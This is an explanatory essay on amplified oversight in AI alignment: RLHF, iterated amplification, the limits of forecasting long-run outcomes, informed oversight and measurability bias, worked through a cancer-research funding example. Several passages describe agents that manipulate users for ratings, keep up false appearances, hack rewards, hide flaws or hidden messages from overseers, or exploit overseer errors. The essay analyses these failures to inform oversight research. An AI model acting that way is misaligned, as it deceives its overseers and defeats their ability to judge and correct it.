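# Forecasting as the limit on amplified oversight of long-run outcomes

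## How does an amplified overseer judge an action?

In AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, an overseer judges a system's actions and supplies the reward that trains it. The overseer can be one person, a team, or people working with AI assistants. Amplification makes the overseer more capable by giving it more time, more copies of itself or more AI help. Researchers proposed it because AI systems can produce work that a person alone cannot check. But even a heavily amplified overseer judges an action at a particular moment, the evaluation time, and can use only the information that exists by then. Some consequences of an action appear years later, so the overseer has to forecast these long-run outcomes.

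Suppose an AI agent that advises a research funder proposes a programme of basic cell biology. Nobody expects the work to help patients soon, but it might improve cancer treatment decades from now. The overseer has to score the proposal this month so that training can continue. This example is adapted from one that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind much of the work on amplification, uses to explain why long horizons are a problem for training.

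### Reward and human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. The training algorithm then makes the agent more likely to take actions that led to high reward. A short program can compute the reward for Go or a video game, but not for most useful tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward something other than good cooking.

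Their method puts human judgment where the formula would have been. A person watches two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every step in a clip a predicted reward r̂, and training fits those numbers so that

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)),

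where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the totals for the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The agent then trains against the reward model, which is cheap to consult, while the person keeps judging fresh clips. With 700 comparisons the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, which is something a person can recognise without being able to demonstrate it.

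The same experiments show how closely the reward depends on what the judge can see. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people can't see torque in a video. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of continuing as the agent's behaviour changed, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical volleys.

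A clip of a backflip shows everything that matters for judging it, but a clip of the cancer programme's first two years would mostly show people setting up a laboratory and wouldn't show how the programme turns out.

### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

In an essay on how a failure of alignment might unfold, Christiano distinguishes goals that can be reached by trial and error from goals that require understanding. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading voters like Bob and repeat the ones that work, or they can build a good predictive model of Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that lead him to vote for her. Now suppose they want to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. Bob's vote doesn't show whether the help was good, and the society that follows comes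 later and has many other causes. Christiano argues that helping Bob in this way requires understanding what one is doing and why it will lead to good outcomes. Data are still useful, but that understanding is needed to know what to learn from them.

Christiano lists other pairs of this kind: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life. The first goal in each pair was always easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ways to achieve any goal that somebody can score. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) describes a scenario in which institutions hand more and more influence to AI systems that optimise measurable stand-ins, and by the time the stand-ins diverge from the real goals, people can no longer take the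 influence back. Clarke also thinks the original essay lacks detail on why people could not reverse the process and on how bad the result would be. Only the distinction between the two kinds of goal matters here, and it does not depend on that outcome.

Developers pick an AI system by trial and error, so the system ends up using its understanding to do well on whatever they were able to score. This is true even if a capable system would understand voters, crime or cells perfectly well and would not itself work by trial and error.

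The cancer programme is the same kind of case as helping Bob. A funder can count papers, citations and patents within a few years, and could train an agent on those counts. The agent would be good at proposing research that yields papers. But no early count can establish whether the research is a step towards better treatment, because that depends on biology and on how medicine develops.

### Iterated amplification

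Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, aimed amplification at tasks of this second sort, which they call "beyond human scale". Their examples include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A person might be able to judge the results in the very long run, say by watching economic growth for several years, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. In practice developers use a short-term proxy, such as user-reported satisfaction. This may track long-term benefit to society well enough until an agent optimises it hard. The agent may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

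Iterated amplification instead combines judgments on smaller questions into a judgment on a large one. It involves a person, H, and an AI system, X, which starts out untrained.

1. H takes a question, such as whether the cancer programme deserves funding, and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of X answer these and H combines the answers. H and the copies together are the amplified overseer, Amplify^H(X).
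2. A further model, H′, learns to imitate H's part of the work, that is, choosing subquestions and combining answers. This saves human time.
3. H′ and copies of X work through many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to give, directly and quickly, the answers that the slower group arrived at. The improved X then serves as the assistant in step 1, and the cycle continues.

At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those next. The gain per round can be small, because gains accumulate over many rounds. Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies working together need only do, say, 10% better than one copy for the group to be worth learning from. In a comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises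 Christiano's scheme, a reader calculates the growth for a group of one person and two copies of the latest system. After n rounds, the system imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds.

The guest post compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search through possible moves improves on a neural network's first guess, and the network then learns to predict what the search would have found. But the rules of Go determine who wins, while nothing outside the process of iterated amplification defines a good answer. The standard comes from how the person chooses to split questions and weigh the replies.

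In step 4, X learns by imitation, as in the 2018 experiments. Christiano and colleagues expected that many real applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train X to maximise it. In this version the overseer scores actions, which carries the risk of reward hacking, where the agent earns a high score through behaviour the designers did not want.

An appendix to the 2018 paper splits up a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The authors picked this case partly because data on the long-term health of transit systems arrive with a ten-year delay. H asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong. The question of usefulness splits further, and one branch is to forecast capacity and likely usage. That branch splits into evaluating current usage, correcting for measurement problems and extrapolating the trend.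 Splitting the question leaves smaller forecasts to make, with better-organised evidence under them. The cancer programme would split in much the same way, into costs, the record of similar laboratories, the strength of the preliminary data and the chance that a finding about cells ever becomes a treatment.

The 2018 experiments tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. It learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and Amodei describe the idea as being in its very early stages in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). The experiments are good evidence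 that the loop can be stable, but they provide no evidence about forecasting, because a computer could work out every answer immediately.

Google DeepMind has since made the broader idea part of its plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "amplified oversight" that should give a signal as good as that of a human who understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. This standard is demanding, but it does not include knowledge of how things later turned out.

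Results with real people are less encouraging than the toy problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes them as "promising but mixed" and reports that CriticGPT, an AI critic, did better than individual humans, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. In one of their methods, the AI splits the task, fills in the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to the person. With this help, the accuracy of the majority vote of three raters rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the items that Google's Gemini model got wrong by itself, the help made people more likely to share the model's mistakes, and accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

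This comparison of conditions was not a clean causal test, and it tried only one round of assistance, with the AI doing the splitting, the reverse of Christiano's arrangement. It is still relevant to the assumption the scheme depends on, that a person coordinating copies of X does better than X. The overseer may also fail to keep up with the system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, which found that success rates fell under every protocol as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

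### Consequences forty years away

Shi and colleagues could mark their raters right or wrong because every item came with a reference answer. The cancer programme will not have one for decades. Christiano discusses this difficulty when considering how to design rewards. Someone who cares only about human happiness may still want an agent to advance basic science, because the science will one day improve cancer treatment. An agent rewarded for human happiness would in principle discover this by itself, but Christiano argues that in practice nobody can train an agent on a forty-year horizon.

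Reinforcement learning needs many rounds of acting, seeing the result and adjusting. If each result takes forty years, two rounds take eighty. A very rich funder could get more data from each round by running thousands of programmes side by side, but the Pong result suggests that one large batch would be a poor substitute for repeated rounds, because the adjusted agent will propose programmes unlike those in the batch.

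Christiano sees only one real approach, which is to let the reward express what the overseer *expects* the long-term consequences to be. The overseer predicts what will happen and also judges how good that would be. One way to write this is

R(a) = E[V | a, s],

where a is the action, s is whatever the overseer has seen of its early results, V is the value of everything that eventually follows, and E is the overseer's own expectation. A reward of this kind is a form of approval, and judging this way is foresight evaluation. Hindsight evaluation would wait and look at V itself.

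The formula includes s because the overseer can wait to see some of an action's results before judging it. Christiano notes that one can carry out the action first and watch its short-term consequences, and that the overseer can also be given any data the training process could have used. For the cancer programme, the funder might pay for a pilot year and have the overseer score the proposal afterwards. The evaluation would then take place one year later, and the overseer would still have to forecast the remaining thirty-nine years.

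Noise in the overseer's estimates is a further problem. Christiano imagines an overseer who tries to value a cup of coffee by estimating Alice's happiness a year from now with the coffee, estimating it again without, and subtracting. The errors in the two estimates would be much larger than the effect of the coffee. An overseer who estimated cancer deaths in 2066 with and without one research programme would face the same problem. As a partial remedy, Christiano suggests comparing two actions directly and judging which is better and by how much, in the hope that errors common to both cancel. But the funder can usually carry out only one of the two, so the overseer has early results for one programme and a guess about the other.

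At the end of a pilot year, the overseer's knowledge of the programme would look roughly like this:

| Fact about the programme | Status | What the overseer goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Its budget, staff and written plan | Observed | The proposal |
| The measurements from the pilot year | Observed | The laboratory's records |
| Whether those measurements support the proposed mechanism | Inferred | Statistics, knowledge of biology |
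| Whether the agent's plan passes over an earlier failed attempt | Inferred | A search of the literature, the agent's reasoning if the overseer can inspect it |
| Whether other groups will build on the findings | Forecast | The history of similar fields |
| Whether a treatment reaches patients, and how much it helps them | Forecast | All of the above |
| What the same money would have achieved elsewhere | Forecast | Comparison with programmes that nobody ran |

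Amplification helps with the facts that the overseer must infer. Christiano gives the example of an agent that "paints" an original picture by altering an existing one. The agent needed only one source, but an overseer checking for copying has to consider every existing picture. A crowd of assistants can do this kind of search for failed experiments as well as for paintings. More thinking also improves forecasts, but only as far as the evidence available at evaluation time allows.

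When the overseer's forecast is the reward, its quality limits what the agent can learn. Christiano says that this limits the learner's competence "in some sense", but the agent can still come up with a programme that no overseer would have thought of, just as the hopping robot learned backflips from people who only had to recognise one. Training cannot teach the agent to prefer the better of two programmes when the overseer ranks them the wrong way round. If the overseer gives programme A a 5% chance of leading to a treatment and programme B a 2% chance, and a better-informed judge would swap the figures, training pushes the agent towards A. A more capable agent will only be better at finding programmes like A. A consistent bias in the forecasts, for instance towards benefits that are easy to measure, would pass into the agent in the same way.

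Christiano concludes that reinforcement learning with an unaided human overseer will only ever produce human-level reasoning about long-term consequences. Amplification is the proposed way past that limit. It treats reasoning well as a short-term task, which people can supervise, and then runs the reasoning for longer. In a later round, the overseer of the cancer programme would forecast with the help of assistants trained in earlier rounds to weigh biological evidence. Those assistants could draw on the history of research programmes from the 1980s, but not on the outcome of any forty-year programme they had scored themselves.

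## What can more thinking reveal, and what must wait for events?

An overseer who scores the cancer programme with the help of many assistants can still get the forecast wrong, either by drawing poor conclusions from the evidence or because the evidence leaves the question open, so that even perfect reasoning could give only a probability. More thinking helps only with the first problem. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, separates these two sources of error exactly.

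### The floor under forecast error

Let U be the outcome the overseer cares about, for instance the number of lives the programme eventually saves, and let I be all the information available at evaluation time. Among all the cases that look the same given I, the average outcome is E[U|I]. The law states that

Var(U) = Var(E[U|I]) + E[Var(U|I)].

Var(U) is how much outcomes vary overall. Var(E[U|I]) is how much the average outcome differs between groups of cases with different information, and a perfect reasoner could predict this part. E[Var(U|I)], the irreducible uncertainty, is the average variation within those groups, among cases that look identical at evaluation time but turn out differently.

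Now let the overseer announce any number g(I) worked out from the same information. The mean squared error of that judgment is

E[(U − g(I))²] = E[Var(U|I)] + E[(E[U|I] − g(I))²].

The two terms simply add, because within each group the outcomes above the average balance those below it. The last term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero when the overseer's judgment is E[U|I]. No judgment computed from I can therefore have a mean squared error below E[Var(U|I)], even if ten million copies of an AI system work on it for a year.

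In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues used this split to study why people's lives are hard to predict. They call the floor "irreducible error" and the error above it "learning error". Their data came from a study of thousands of American children born around 2000. Hundreds of researchers had competed to predict the children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey items collected by age 9. The best algorithm's squared error was only 19% lower than the error from guessing the average for everyone.

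Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and during the term those grades covered he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. After his mother found out, his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella began to struggle at school after her father died. Both events came after the last survey available to the algorithms, so no analysis of the surveys could have taken them into account.

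Some of the missing facts did exist by age 9, but nobody had asked about them, or the survey had recorded them only in broad categories. These gaps are part of the floor too, because a better algorithm cannot recover answers that nobody collected, although someone could have collected them. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, therefore object to calling an outcome unpredictable without saying what information the forecaster had. They argue that nobody can know how close today's forecasts are to the best possible ones, because nobody knows what data people will be able to collect later. They expect the unavoidable error to grow with the time until the event. Someone's vote at the next election, for example, is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

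### What computation adds

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, can make amplification look pointless. Suppose X is a laboratory's records, Y is whether a treatment ever reaches patients, and t is any procedure that someone applies to the records without consulting anything else. Then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. In words, processing data cannot add information about the world outside the data. A brilliant thousand-page analysis of the records would tell an ideal reader nothing that this reader had not already worked out from the records themselves.

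Real overseers cannot work out everything that their information implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so by the standard measure the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. But it is almost useless to anyone who cannot break the code, until somebody else decrypts it.

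Xu and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let F be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Each rule looks at X and gives a probability for every possible Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in F can achieve,

H_F(Y|X) = min over f in F of E[−log f(Y|X)],

where the penalty is large when the rule gave a low probability to what happened. Let H_F(Y) be the same quantity for an observer who doesn't see X. The usable information in X about Y is then H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X). If F contains only linear rules, for example, then X may hold a great deal of information about Y in a tangled form and very little that is usable, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. Decrypting a message increases its usable information. There is no conflict with the data-processing inequality,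 which in effect assumes an observer who can use every possible rule.

Amplification can be understood as enlarging F. An overseer with assistants can follow up a chemical pathway or check a statistical method that they couldn't before. When F grows, H_F(Y|X) can only fall or stay the same. Once F contains every possible rule, H_F(Y|X) equals the ordinary conditional entropy, which plays the same role for this penalty as E[Var(U|I)] does for squared error. But these results apply to the best rule in F, and a group may settle on a worse one. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, Gemini's help led raters to share its mistakes.

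Computation can sometimes extract a surprising amount. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules, without human data. The rules and the training algorithm both have short descriptions, yet the trained network plays better than any person. By a standard information measure, it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues instead divide information into structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator falls entirely in the random part for anyone without the seed, even though a short program produces every digit.

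A limited observer of a chaotic system, such as the equations Edward Lorenz derived from a simple model of the atmosphere, cannot predict its exact state far ahead but can learn how often each kind of state occurs. Small errors in measuring the starting point grow quickly, so the precision of those measurements limits how much more computing can help predict the exact state. A forecast of the cancer programme could well be similar. The overseer might use the history of comparable research to estimate the odds of a treatment well, yet have no idea which laboratory will make the decisive finding.

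### Choosing between two projects

A small example shows how much reasoning can achieve when most of the uncertainty remains. Suppose every project a funder considers either succeeds (U = 1) or fails (U = 0). On the best reading of the evidence, half of the projects have a 0.7 chance of success and half have a 0.3 chance. An unaided judge cannot tell the two kinds apart and gives each project a 0.5 chance. Half of all projects do succeed, so this judge is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

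The unaided judge always gives a probability of 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. An ideal forecaster gives 0.7 for the better kind, for an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the average is the same for the worse kind. By the law of total variance, 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.21, so perfect reasoning removes 0.04, or 16% of the squared error. The other 0.21 remains until the event, when the error falls to zero.

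Now suppose the funder must choose between one project of each kind, and their outcomes are independent. The unaided judge can do no better than choosing at random, which succeeds half the time. The ideal forecaster picks the better kind and succeeds with probability 0.7. Someone who already knew both outcomes would fail only if both projects were going to fail, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so they would succeed with probability 0.79.

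| Judge | Mean squared error | Chance that the chosen project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, says 0.5 for every project | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ideal forecaster, says 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Someone who knows the outcomes | 0 | 0.79 |

Ideal reasoning captures 0.20 of the possible improvement of 0.29, or about 69%, although 84% of the squared error remains. The funder only needs to know which project is better, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough to determine that, even though both are far from certain.

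Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), argue for measuring uncertainty this way, as the expected loss from the best available choice in the decision at hand. If the decision is to name a number and the loss is squared error, their measure is the variance. If the decision is which project to fund and a failed project counts as a loss of 1, the uncertainty falls from 0.50 to 0.30 with ideal reasoning and to 0.21 with knowledge of the outcomes. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore reasonably disagree about how uncertain they are if they face different decisions.

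The 69% depends on which projects are available. If both are of the better kind, the ideal forecaster can't tell which is more likely to succeed and does no better than choosing by coin flip. Either way the chance of success is 0.7, whereas knowing the outcomes would raise it to 0.91. With five projects of each kind, someone who knew the outcomes could almost always pick one that succeeds. The ideal forecaster would still have a 0.7 chance, so the share captured by reasoning would drop to 40%. The example also assumes ideal reasoning. How closely real forecasters approach it has to be measured, as discussed later.

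For training, the 0.79 is less of a loss than it looks. An agent has to choose before the outcomes exist, so if it has the same information as the ideal forecaster, no reward can train it to do better than 0.7. It would even learn more slowly from outcomes than from ideal forecasts. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 distinguish the two kinds of project immediately, but an agent that sees only successes and failures needs about eleven projects of each kind before the expected gap in success rates is twice its standard error.

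### Getting more information

To go below the floor, the overseer has to enlarge I, for example by running an experiment or delaying the judgment until more has happened.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a simple example to show that the choice of experiment matters more than the quantity of data. A hidden fair coin has landed heads or tails. Measurements in one place are random noise unrelated to the coin, while a measurement in a second place shows directly how it landed. The forecaster has data only from the first place and must predict a measurement in the second. A million more observations from the first place would not reduce the forecaster's uncertainty at all, but a single observation from the second would reveal how the coin landed.

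The cancer programme could be in this position if the open question is whether a mechanism found in mouse cells also works in human tumours. If nothing measured in mice depends on the answer, the overseer's assistants can read every mouse study and learn nothing about it, but one experiment on human tissue might settle it. Real data would seldom be so cleanly divided. Young also works out a version in which a small fraction of the ordinary data is informative. More data then helps, but the amount needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. If one observation in ten thousand is informative, a thousand observations will usually contain none.

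Most experiments give an imperfect signal. For the two kinds of project described earlier, suppose a one-year pilot gives a good result for 80% of the projects that will eventually succeed and for 20% of those that will fail. If a project has a 0.7 chance of success, an ideal forecaster raises that probability to 0.90 after a good result and lowers it to 0.37 after a bad one. The average squared error falls from 0.21 to about 0.14. If the funder pilots both projects before choosing, the chance of picking a success rises from 0.70 to 0.74. The gain is small because the funder switches projects only when the better one does badly and the worse one does well.

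Waiting provides evidence without anyone having to design an experiment. As events happen, I grows to include them, and the expected squared error of the best forecast falls or stays the same. Someone who judged Charles's prospects after that term would have known about the basement. But waiting may only add more uninformative data, such as another ten years of mouse studies.

Delay also slows training, since each round of feedback has to wait for its score. Meanwhile, people either use an agent whose recent decisions nobody has scored, or hold it back and lose the good it would have done. A late score cannot undo the action. The conditions that made the action work may also have changed by then, so the agent learns what worked ten years ago. Running trials before committing to an action avoids some of the harm, but trials take time too.

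An overseer with a limited budget therefore has to decide whether to spend it on more thinking or more information, which requires some idea of which is lacking. Agreement among assistants is a poor guide. Engineers often train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that they lack knowledge. Young proves that, under some kinds of training, this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In Young's experiments, the disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand with no change in the real uncertainty. Copies of a single system are even less likely to disagree, so a thousand assistants who all say 0.7 may have reached the limit of what more thinking can reveal, or may all have missed the same evidence. A more direct check is to give the assistants more time on cases with known outcomes and see whether their forecasts improve,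 although a lack of improvement might mean that they are stuck rather than short of information.

### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

Irreducible uncertainty limits how well anyone can choose, but by itself it gives an agent nothing to exploit. Suppose the overseer and the agent both know only that each of certain projects has a 0.7 chance of success. About three in ten will fail, but the agent cannot tell which ones, so it cannot get a high score for a project it expects to go badly.

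The general argument takes one step. Let K be what the agent knows when it compares actions. If I includes everything in K, and the overseer's score is the ideal forecast E[U|I], then for each action

E[E[U|I] | K] = E[U|K].

The score the agent expects equals the outcome it expects, so the action with the highest expected score is also the one with the best expected outcome. *Informed oversight*, a page on Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, states this condition as a requirement that the overseer's score be an "efficient estimate" of the true value relative to the agent. This means the agent must be unable to predict in which direction the score is wrong.

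If the agent knows something that the overseer doesn't, the overseer's floor splits in two:

E[Var(U|I)] = E[Var(E[U|I,K] | I)] + E[Var(U|I,K)].

The first term on the right is variation that the agent can predict and the overseer cannot. The second is variation that neither can predict. The unaided judge who says 0.5 for every project has a squared error of 0.25. An agent that can tell the two kinds of project apart can predict 0.04 of this but not the remaining 0.21. That 0.04 corresponds to the whole difference between success rates of 0.7 and 0.3. If the worse projects have slightly more polished proposals, and the polish raises the judge's score from 0.50 to 0.52, training pushes the agent towards the worse projects. The average score then goes up while the success rate falls to 0.3. The judge was calibrated over all projects, but its scores are too high for the ones that the agent selects.

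Christiano proposes a test that requires a reward function to capture our preferences only "for all that the agent can tell". If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should not be able to predict which we would prefer. The unaided judge fails because the agent can see a difference between two projects that both score 0.5. The ideal forecaster passes as long as the agent has no further evidence, even though the forecaster is often wrong about individual projects. Passing the test is much easier than knowing the future, but it gets harder as the agent becomes better informed.

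Oversight can also fail when no future event is involved. In Christiano's example of an agent that copies a picture and presents it as original, all the relevant evidence already exists, and the overseer may be far more intelligent than the agent. But that evidence includes the computation that produced the picture, which the overseer may not have. Developers can show the overseer which painting the agent copied if it looked one up, but this is much harder if the agent memorised the painting during training. They could also train the agent to explain its choices, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower its score.

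Arbital has a similar example with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but usually finds a different solution and can't tell whether the agent's part belongs to a correct one. A commenter on the page notes that rewarding the agent for showing the rest easily fixes this, and contrasts it with an agent that must produce a picture of a cat with no hidden message. There is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message, even though a message that is there can be exposed. Long-run plans are closer to the cat picture, because an agent can point to evidence that its cancer programme will work but can't show in a page or two that it hasn't hidden a flaw in the plan. An agent that will help run the programme may also know, unlike the overseer, what it intends to do later.

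The overseer could give a low score to any action whose rationale they cannot follow. This is safer, but it rules out actions that work for reasons that are hard to discover, and a competitor who trains on results would use those actions. More amplification might eventually let the overseer understand such an action, but by then the agent may be capable enough to find others that are even harder to understand.

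Christiano later tried to define what it would take for an overseer to know everything the agent knows. His definition relies on trust. Suppose we learn what the overseer and the agent each believe about any question. The overseer is better informed if we would always expect the truth to match the overseer's belief, whatever the agent believes. He does not require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because even someone who learns an extra true fact will move in the wrong direction on some questions. The definition depends on who is doing the trusting, which Christiano regards as a defect. It also does not specify how to ascribe beliefs to a neural network, which we cannot simply ask.

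Even an overseer who knows everything the agent knows may reason badly, and training can reward the agent for exploiting the overseer's errors without the agent being aware of them. Suppose an overseer scores ten projects that each have a 0.5 chance of success, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.65. Training then reinforces whatever led the agent to that project, and if the overseer makes the same error about similar projects, the agent will learn to propose more of them.

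## Does judging by forecast favour goals that are easy to measure?

An overseer's errors do more harm when they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose the funder must choose between the cancer programme and a screening campaign whose benefits will show up in hospital records within a year. If overseers tend to score such campaigns too high relative to basic research, the agent learns to propose screening campaigns. Foresight evaluation would then bring back the preference for measurable goals that it was meant to avoid.

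Measurability bias is a systematic tendency to favour actions whose benefits are easy to measure over better actions whose benefits are harder to measure. "Better" has to mean better on the evidence available at evaluation time, because nobody can blame a funder for missing what no evidence showed. One possible test is to compare the eventual outcomes of actions that received the same score. If the ones with hard-to-measure benefits do better on average, the scores were biased against them.

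### Why forecasts might lean towards the measurable

People learn to forecast by finding out when they were wrong. A forecast of attendance at a screening campaign can be checked within months, but a forecaster may retire before anyone knows the medical value of a finding about cells. Developers who train AI forecasters face the same shortage of feedback, and they tend to drop questions that nobody can resolve. Forecasting skill may therefore be worst where outcomes are hardest to measure.

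*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI safety research tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The researchers note that experiments in physics have usually exposed such errors in the end. This works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. A funder of forty-year programmes is even worse placed than a psychologist to discover mistakes. But poor feedback only explains why errors survive, and a forecaster who is never corrected could just as easily be too hopeful about basic research as too dismissive of it.

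People tend to give more weight to information when it is presented as numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this with more than 23,000 participants. In one, people chose between an expensive, well-rated hotel and a cheaper one with a lower rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and the other half saw the reverse. The better-rated hotel was chosen by 51.6% of those who saw the ratings as numbers, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers. People also favoured the option that was better on the numerical measure when choosing whom to promote, which public works project to pursue and where to send real donations.

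Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how easily people can compare numbers. The effect shrank when the numbers were harder to process. It was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, so expert overseers may be no less prone to it. In a follow-up about restaurants, putting a number on an attribute did not lead participants to infer that it was more important.

The experiments tested how people use information, not how they forecast, since none of the hotel facts lay in the future. But the same distortion could affect the funder, who would have hospital figures for the screening campaign and paragraphs about mechanisms for the cancer programme. In one experiment, the distortion appeared when one attribute was a number and the other was described in words, compared with choices in which both were numbers or both were words. This suggests that requiring an overseer to state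 an expected value for every action would be a partial remedy, because it puts both benefits in the same form, though a number alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

### Why a calibrated forecast does not lean

The argument on the other side is short. An ideal forecaster's score is E[U|I], the average outcome given the information I. Whether a benefit will be easy to measure is something the overseer already knows when judging the action, so it is part of I. Let M stand for this fact. Then

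E[U − E[U|I] | M] = 0.

The forecaster's errors average zero among the easy-to-measure actions and, separately, among the hard-to-measure ones. The forecasts for the cancer programme will have larger errors, but the overestimates will balance the underestimates.

The argument requires calibration within each group, a stronger condition than calibration overall. Suppose a forecaster is right on average about early benefits but scores late ones 0.8 too low. In a test with 95 early questions and 5 late ones, the average error would be only 0.04. A good record on questions that resolve soon therefore cannot rule out a large bias on the others.

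### Weighing an early estimate against a late one

An ideal forecaster can still have good reasons to prefer the screening campaign often. Suppose projects' true effects are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 0, where 0 is the effect of the average project the funder sees. The overseer starts with a raw estimate equal to the true effect plus an error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for benefits that appear early and 2 for benefits that appear late.

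The raw estimate is not yet the best forecast. A very high estimate probably comes from a good project and a lucky error together, so the overseer should move it towards the average for projects of that kind. With normally distributed errors, the best forecast is

m + w(s − m), where w = v / (v + σ²).

Here s is the raw estimate, m and v are the mean and variance of the true effects, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The mean m is what the overseer would expect before seeing any estimate. The weight w is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for early benefits and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for late ones.

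Now suppose the screening campaign has a raw estimate of 1 and the cancer programme has a raw estimate of 2.

| | Screening campaign (early) | Cancer programme (late) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best forecast if both kinds average 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Best forecast if late benefits really average 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

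With both averages at 0, the campaign wins by 0.8 to 0.4, although its raw estimate was half as large. The overseer is right to favour it, because among many pairs with these same estimates, the early project would be better on average.

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) uses the same formula to explain why people seem impatient. Its imaginary decision-maker cares about the future as much as the present but predicts future benefits less accurately. If the variance of the prediction error grows in proportion to time, the weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + αt), where α is the error variance after one year divided by the variance of true effects. To an outsider, this looks like a preference for early rewards. With α = 0.25, the weight is 0.8 after one year, 0.2 after sixteen years and about 0.09 after forty.

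Gabaix and Laibson mention an experiment in which monkeys behaved as though a reward lost 10% of its value with each second of delay. When the researchers kept the timing the same but presented the choice as a foraging task, the monkeys showed very little impatience. They had apparently not understood the first task. Under Gabaix and Laibson's model, people who know more or have longer to think will similarly appear more patient.

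If amplification cut the error on the cancer programme from 2 to 1 through more thinking, and the estimate stayed at 2, the weight would rise to 0.5 and the forecast to 1.0, enough to beat the campaign. But more thinking would not remove the part of the error that comes from missing evidence, so some of the caution about late benefits would remain.

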